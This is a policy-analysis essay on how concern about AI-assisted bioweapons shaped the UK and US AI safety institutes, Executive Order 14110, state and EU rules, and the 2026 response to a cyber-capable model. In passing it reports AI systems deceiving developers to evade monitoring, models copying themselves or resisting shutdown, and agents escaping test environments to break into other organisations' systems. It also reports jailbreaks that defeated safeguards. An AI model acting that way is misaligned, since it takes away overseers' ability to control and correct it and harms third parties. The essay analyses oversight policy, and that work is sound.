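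Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers chose two main subjects, misuse (for example, in biological attacks or cyberattacks) and loss of control, according to *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that covered both. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

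Sunak had announced a permanent institute a week earlier. In that speech he began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons and ended it with people losing control of AI completely. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), opens by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". It sets four priorities for testing:

- abilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, including in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks
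- effects on society, such as bias, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- the security of AI systems and their safeguards
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive people, copy itself or adapt to attempts to stop it

Britain's institute therefore covered more than biology from the start. Biology may still have made it easier to argue for a public body. According to the founding document, only governments can run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge. That argument is stronger for weapons, about which governments know things that companies do not, than for deceptive alignment, on which the leading experts were outside government.

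### What the institute tested first

The AI Security Institute published its first detailed results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. It had tested five models that were already in public use, and the report covers four kinds of test.

| Subject | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as human experts |
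| Cyber | 105 hacking challenges, most of them for secondary school pupils | The best models solved more than half of the largest school-level set but struggled with university-level challenges |
| Autonomous agents | Tasks such as software engineering, from under an hour to as much as 20 hours of expert work | The best two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions, with and without a simple jailbreak | With a jailbreak, models answered almost every question at least once in five attempts |

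The agent tests were partly about misalignment. The institute wanted to know how well models could work without supervision, because a model that could do so might do things nobody had intended. The tests measured only this ability, and not whether models tended to act in unintended ways.

The most alarming result was in biology, the subject where models already matched experts. The institute still planned more work in all four areas rather than concentrating on biology. It also planned to model new chemistry and biology tasks on its hacking challenges and agent tests. If biology had set the pattern for everything else, as the framing claim suggests, one would expect the hacking and agent tests to be modelled on the biology tasks instead.

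The tests did share software called Inspect, which the institute built and released for anyone to use. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that other governments and some leading developers were using it by November 2024. Money spent on Inspect for a biology test therefore also helped people testing for other risks. But the hacking and agent tests needed such software at least as much as the biology questions did, so biology deserves only part of the credit.

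The institute had tested 16 models by then. Ilott and Leung also describe the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments agreed that some AI abilities need safeguards. In the text they negotiated, the governments singled out help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 a new UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasises chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It does not mention loss of control, and it says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

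In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the change. It saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later the government told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute then did more work on misalignment, launching the Alignment Project that July and devoting a rising share of its published posts to the subject.

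In 2023 the institute planned to test for biased answers, discrimination and harm to privacy. It still studies how AI could influence people's views, but bias is no longer a focus. Critics such as Deborah Raji had feared that talk of catastrophe would push such harms aside, and at this institute they were largely right. But biology was only one part of the turn to national security, which also covered cyberattacks, fraud and defence.

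In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute still could not make a company hand over a model, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on the companies' goodwill. By November 2024 ministers had announced plans to give the institute a basis in law, but two years later a parliamentary committee report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), still listed the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps in British law.

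By then the government was pursuing new powers through a cybersecurity bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it was considering how the bill could protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight, and how companies should report near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a clause the government proposed in October would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Three years of concern about bioweapons had not produced such powers.

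### The American institute became narrower

Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute on 1 November 2023, in a London speech in which she warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" and cyberattacks. She argued that existing harms deserved attention too, and said the threat is also existential for an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

The Commerce Department gave the institute a broad initial remit to develop standards for testing AI models, help people identify AI-made content, and study both new risks and known harms. In April 2024 Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. That November the institute set up a group of federal agencies to test models for national security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

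The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also wanted it to look for harmful foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing (NIST, 2025).

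The new administration disliked the language of AI safety and could have closed the US institute, but it kept the staff, the contacts with developers and the tests for weapons and cyberattacks. This is the best American evidence that the biological case built the safety institutes. Work on a concrete danger such as a biological attack was probably easier to defend than work on a general concern about misalignment.

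Biology was one of several reasons to keep the institute. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public. Rivalry with China also gave the institute a purpose that the administration valued. In September 2025, the institute published an evaluation comparing the performance and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models.

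Lutnick did not include loss of control among the risks he named, so the biological case may have helped save an institute whose official priorities then excluded that wider risk. This is the opposite of the outcome in the institution claim, which is a wider remit.

The institute's 2026 name, CAISSI, refers to "Super Intelligence" and suggests wider ambitions, but outsiders cannot easily check what it does. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for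 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14110 counted as dangerous

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules applied to what it called "dual-use foundation models". These were large, general-purpose models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

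- It makes it much easier for people who are not experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.
- It evades human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these abilities. The central definition included loss of control from the start.

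Developers had to tell the government about their training of such models, who held the weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Until official testing guidance was ready, the order required them to report results on help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biological weapons came first on this shorter list, which omitted chemical and nuclear weapons.

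The order set two temporary computing thresholds for deciding who had to report, 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

The lower threshold is the clearest sign that concern about biology shaped the order. The order set no special threshold for models trained mainly on computer code, although the definition also covered cyberattacks.

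The biological case may also have helped justify the reporting duty legally. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A model that helps terrorists make a weapon fits that purpose more plainly than one that gives biased answers, but so does a model that helps with cyberattacks. The same part of the order also dealt with foreign customers who train large models on American cloud computers, which reflects concern about rival states.

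President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring reports every three months, but had not finished it. The federal reporting duty therefore lasted less than 15 months. The institute survived because Commerce had set it up separately, and it kept the voluntary testing agreements it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

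### The laws that came next

Much of the order's approach reappeared in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring its text close to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. The table describes the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before those changes, because that version shows what its drafters chose on their own.

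Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act is binding and presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | CBRN weapons |
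| Cyberattacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Only where the model's conduct would be a serious crime | Offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Serious crimes by a model without meaningful human involvement | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No fixed number |
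| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The rules in California, the EU and New York all cover more than biology. California and the EU name loss of control directly, and New York's original text covered part of it. Under that text, an action the model took without a user's request could also count as a safety incident if it showed that serious harm had become more likely.

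California's law goes furthest on misalignment in its reporting rules. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, before any customer has access. A law written only to stop terrorists from getting advice from AI would not need either rule.

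The lower threshold for biological models, the provision that owed most to biology, ended when Biden's order was revoked, and none of the three measures kept it. California kept the provision on evading human control, and Europe has a similar one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that biology determined what later rules would cover.

The drafters still left out some harms or gave them lower priority. An early draft of the EU code listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final version puts it, along with concentration of power, among further risks that developers should consider. Other parts of the AI Act do address discrimination. California's definition of catastrophe requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up slowly, including most structural risk.

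### Which danger persuaded lawmakers

No vote isolates the effect of the biological example, because politicians usually heard about several dangers together. But the drafting history offers some clues.

Before Biden signed his order, his staff had seen Rocco Casagrande's test tubes, and Biden had seen *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who helped lead the work on the order, told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. These are anecdotes, but together they suggest that the White House worried about both misuse and loss of control.

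In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also put CBRN weapons first in its list of harms, but Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 a year later. Both bills covered biological weapons, so that cannot explain why one failed and the other became law. The bills differed much more in the duties they placed on developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue over serious harm or imminent threats. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents.

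After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations. In their final report of June 2025, they wrote that evidence had grown since their March draft on both models' ability to help novices with CBRN weapons and loss of control. Some of the evidence on weapons came from developers' own biology tests. This is one of the few places where biological testing visibly helped the case for a law that also covers misalignment. But the experts also used evidence on misalignment, so the law might have named loss of control even without the biological evidence.

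The Bletchley Declaration directly affected the text of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed a month after the summit. The Act's introduction repeats the declaration's phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control almost word for word. It then lists risks including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The summit therefore helped bring concerns about biology and misalignment into European law together, without one having to come first.

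### The first large European case is about AI agents

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office was looking into the incidents by October.

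On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which could cover the companies' experiments, but the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Much may depend on whether an experiment still counts as laboratory work once an agent has reached other organisations' computers.

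If the investigations go ahead, officials will be applying rules that name CBRN weapons to a danger unrelated to those weapons. That would support the last step in the claim that the biological case built these institutions, which is that the resulting rules also deal with wider risks. The earlier steps are weaker. The Act named control and self-replication as well as weapons, so the Commission did not have to extend a biological rule to cover AI agents.

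### ChatGPT, extinction and China

Several other events, most importantly the release of ChatGPT, could have produced these institutions without any fear of bioweapons. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators wrote the rules on large-scale risks in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Britain's taskforce dates from spring 2023, and the minister responsible for the institute gave ChatGPT as the reason for founding it.

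Warnings about extinction also came early. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement mentioned pandemics only as another priority, alongside nuclear war. The center also became one of the British taskforce's first partners.

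In the United States, rivalry with China gave the government a reason to keep a testing institute but also made politicians wary of rules that might slow American companies. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, and China signed the declaration.

It remains uncertain whether fear of bioweapons changed when the institutes opened or what they worked on, and a staff list can't settle that. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, with 30 working on biology, 20 on misalignment and 50 on other risks. If the fear made the government open it a year early, that year added 30 person-years of work on biology and 20 on misalignment. Misalignment then gained 0.67 person-years for each one added to biology, which is a displacement rate of −0.67. If the government would have opened it on the same day without the fear, but with 15 people on biology and 35 on misalignment, then the fear moved 15 people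 from misalignment to biology, and the rate is 1.

The biological case is unlikely to have greatly sped up the creation of Britain's safety institute, because the taskforce had its money, chair and promises of access to models before bioweapons became the leading public example of AI risk. It more plausibly helped by bringing in security officials and giving sceptical ministers a danger they already understood. In the United States, the biological case probably mattered most in 2025, when the institute needed a purpose that a new administration would accept. If the institute would otherwise have closed, even the small amount of work it could still do on other risks counts as spillover from the focus on biology.

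## Cyber risk in 2026 as a test of both claims

In April 2026, ten months after the American institute became CAISI, cyber risk suddenly became urgent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The episode was a natural experiment that lets readers compare what happened with what each side would have expected.

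If the focus on AI-assisted bioterrorism had crowded out work on cyber risk, governments would probably have lacked cyber tests, people to run them and procedures for acting on the results. If it had spilled over into that work, officials could probably have used testing teams and access agreements it had helped to create.

### From the announcement to the executive order

Anthropic let its own staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

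Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations.

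In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 17 April, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government was fighting the company in court at the time because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk.

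President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House postponed the signing at the last minute because the president, his advisers and technology executives had objections. He signed the order on 2 June, after officials cut the period of early government access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals almost entirely with computer security. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order expressly does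 not authorise compulsory licensing.

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted version for the public, Fable 5. Officials worried that people would get around Fable's safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. Techzine reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June.

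### Britain already had cyber tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture-the-flag" tasks, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The other kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of its simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that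 a newer version of the model finished that one too in May, in three of ten attempts.

These simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

The prediction that cyber tests would be missing was clearly wrong in Britain. AISI had measured models' cyber abilities since 2023, starting with simple chat questions and moving to harder tasks as models improved. Weeks before Anthropic's announcement, it had published results for seven other models on its two simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

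A weaker version of the crowding-out claim could still be true. With more staff, AISI might have built simulations with active defenders before April 2026, and some of the engineers on its biology team could have helped. Outsiders can't check this without staffing figures for each risk. But a staff shortage that delays the next generation of tests is much less serious than having no tests when a dangerous model appears.

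### Who could use the model

Access agreements offer a better test of spillover, because a government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer shares it. MeriTalk reports that by May 2026 the American institute had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The institute and AISI had already used such access to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

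On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often of models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for classified testing. Alarm about Mythos may have sped up the agreements, but they also fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

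Agencies with much longer experience of computer security often had to wait. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency that helps protect everything from banks to power plants, still had no access two weeks after the announcement. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that it got access in about the second week of June, before the White House had made clear how the agency should use the model. The Decoder and Techzine describe similar difficulties in Europe.

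| Agency | Main job | Access to Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Testing advanced AI | Tested Mythos Preview by April |
| CAISI (United States) | Testing advanced AI | Reportedly testing Mythos Preview by 21 April |
| NSA (United States) | Intelligence and cybersecurity | Using Mythos Preview by 21 April |
| CISA (United States) | Defending civilian networks | Mythos Preview from about 10 June |
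| BSI (Germany) | Cybersecurity | Talks with Anthropic, but no direct access at first |
| ENISA (European Union) | Cybersecurity | Mythos 5, after months of negotiation |

As the spillover claim predicts, both institutes that governments had set up to test AI were among the early users, while three of the four security agencies had to wait. CSIS's analysis likewise describes the June order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies, since the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

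But nationality may explain part of the pattern. Anthropic is American, and Germany and the EU had neither a leading developer nor an institute with Britain's record of testing. The NSA also got early access, though it is not an AI institute. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. These problems had nothing to do with biology, but Axios could not establish whether they had delayed CISA's access.

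How much credit the focus on biology deserves also depends on whether fear of biological attacks helped save the American institute, CAISI, in 2025. If CAISI would have survived anyway, its work on Mythos shows only that testing institutes are useful.

### Tests without a procedure for acting on them

SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, argues that Mythos put cyber risk at the top of the US AI agenda and that governments were underprepared. In its view, Anthropic's restricted release was an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Officials then improvised when Fable came out, raising their concerns in informal conversations.

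SecureBio is right about procedures but less right about tests. Governments could measure what Mythos did, but they had not settled who would decide whether a model was too dangerous, who should get it first, or what a developer had to do after a bad result.

The focus on biology is a poor explanation for this gap. If work on biology had taken up the effort that cyber procedures needed, governments should at least have good procedures for a dangerous biological model, but SecureBio complains that they don't. Developers decide how much access outside biology testers get, often decide what those testers may examine, and have no general duty to act on the findings.

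White House politics is a more direct explanation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a dispute between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Several advisers with technical or policy experience had left or were about to leave.

These disputes also weakened CAISI, the institute that spillover would have relied on. The June order doesn't mention CAISI, though it directs the lead agencies to consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement soon after it appeared. After reports that CAISI also had orders to stop publishing test results, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the White House to let it publish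 and to have it work alongside the NSA.

CAISI still did some public work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI and AISI published jointly on 23 July, found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American ones. Voluntary access remained fragile in Britain too. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its September release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

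### Anthropic's own rules did not cover the danger

The best evidence for crowding out comes from Anthropic rather than from governments. Its system card for Mythos Preview states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The card assesses four risks under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. It covers cyberattacks in a separate section. Anthropic therefore had a detailed if-then commitment for biological weapons, where the danger was still uncertain, but none that required it to withhold a model with demonstrated cyber abilities.

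Anthropic's safeguards were also less developed for cyber than for biological weapons. It had run filters to block help with biological weapons since May 2025. In April 2026 it still had to develop cyber safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the public, and it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

This may reflect the difficulty of telling defensive requests from offensive ones more than neglect. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a web browser may want to repair it or exploit it, and the useful answer is much the same. A strict filter would therefore block many of the people who protect software. METR had also listed cyberattacks among the dangers that company policies covered most often, so attention to biology did not stop other developers from setting a cyber threshold.

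By October, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, which lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer blocks. The company already had a similar process for exempting vetted scientists from its biological filters. It may have reused that experience, although software companies have long checked customers before giving them sensitive tools.

The case that work on biology crowded out work on cyber risk at Anthropic is therefore plausible but incomplete. The case would be much stronger if internal records showed that the company had considered a cyber threshold and put it off because staff were busy with biology.

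### Cyber defence is much older than AI policy

Governments were probably better prepared for Mythos than they would be for most other AI risks. The NSA dates from the 1950s and CISA from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and security specialists had long followed routines for reporting and fixing software flaws. Anthropic noted in its announcement that the first Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had taken place ten years earlier. AISI could also work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which already advised companies on basic protection.

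This older community could put the model to work at once. In June a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Officials would have no comparable network of defenders to call on if a model showed signs of escaping human control or helped a few companies concentrate power. Cyber risk may have withstood competition from biology because it had its own agencies and budgets, so this case is weak evidence about whether misalignment could do the same.

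The danger may also have been less sudden than the reaction suggested. Epoch AI describes the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. If they are right, governments faced a milder test of their readiness than Anthropic's warnings implied. This was also a single episode, in which one company largely chose who would be prepared. If a less cautious developer had released the same model to everyone in April, the lack of procedures would have mattered far more.

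### Did cyber risk displace biology?

After Mythos made cyber risk urgent, biological risk could have been crowded out instead. The clearest sign of this is the June order, which never mentions biological weapons and defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber abilities alone. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noticed the omission on the day of the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of responses by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman warned that the government could fail to see other dangers coming. He wanted the definition to include CBRN weapons and the automation of AI research. Brianna Rosen was more hopeful and applied the institution claim to cyber instead of biology, because she thought even a cyber order would lay institutional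 foundations for dealing with later advances in AI.

Leaving biology out of one order doesn't show that it would otherwise have received more. Without Mythos there might have been no order at all, since the administration had resisted overseeing new models. The cuts to American biodefence had also begun well before April 2026, so cyber risk can't have caused them.

Work on biology continued in 2026. Two days after Trump signed the order, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA. By the summer, White House officials were taking more interest in biological risks, and in October biosecurity received the largest share of Britain's new AI security package.

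Anthropic's reports show no displacement either. The Mythos Preview card has 13 pages on chemical and biological tests and seven on cyber, although Anthropic withheld the model because of cyber risk. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published five months later, has 16 pages on chemical and biological tests and 14 on cyber. In 2026, AISI published far more posts on cyber than before, and also its first two devoted mainly to biology.

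Biosecurity researchers have even used the episode to ask for more biological safeguards. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any AI model it buys or uses, and to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix the problems it finds. It also wants common tests so that models' scores can be compared, and a rule that, by default, only verified users get access to advanced biological abilities. SecureBio would benefit from greater demand for biological tests, but its proposals also address the gap Mythos exposed between measuring a danger and deciding what to do about it.

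The comparison between the two risks is imperfect, as SecureBio partly concedes. AISI could watch Mythos Preview attack a simulated network from start to finish. A biological attacker has to obtain materials and make them work in a laboratory, so the danger is likely to grow gradually without crossing an obvious line. Successive models have scored higher on SecureBio's index of biological abilities, but one reader of its essay asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes an untrained person more dangerous in a real laboratory. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had not settled that question.
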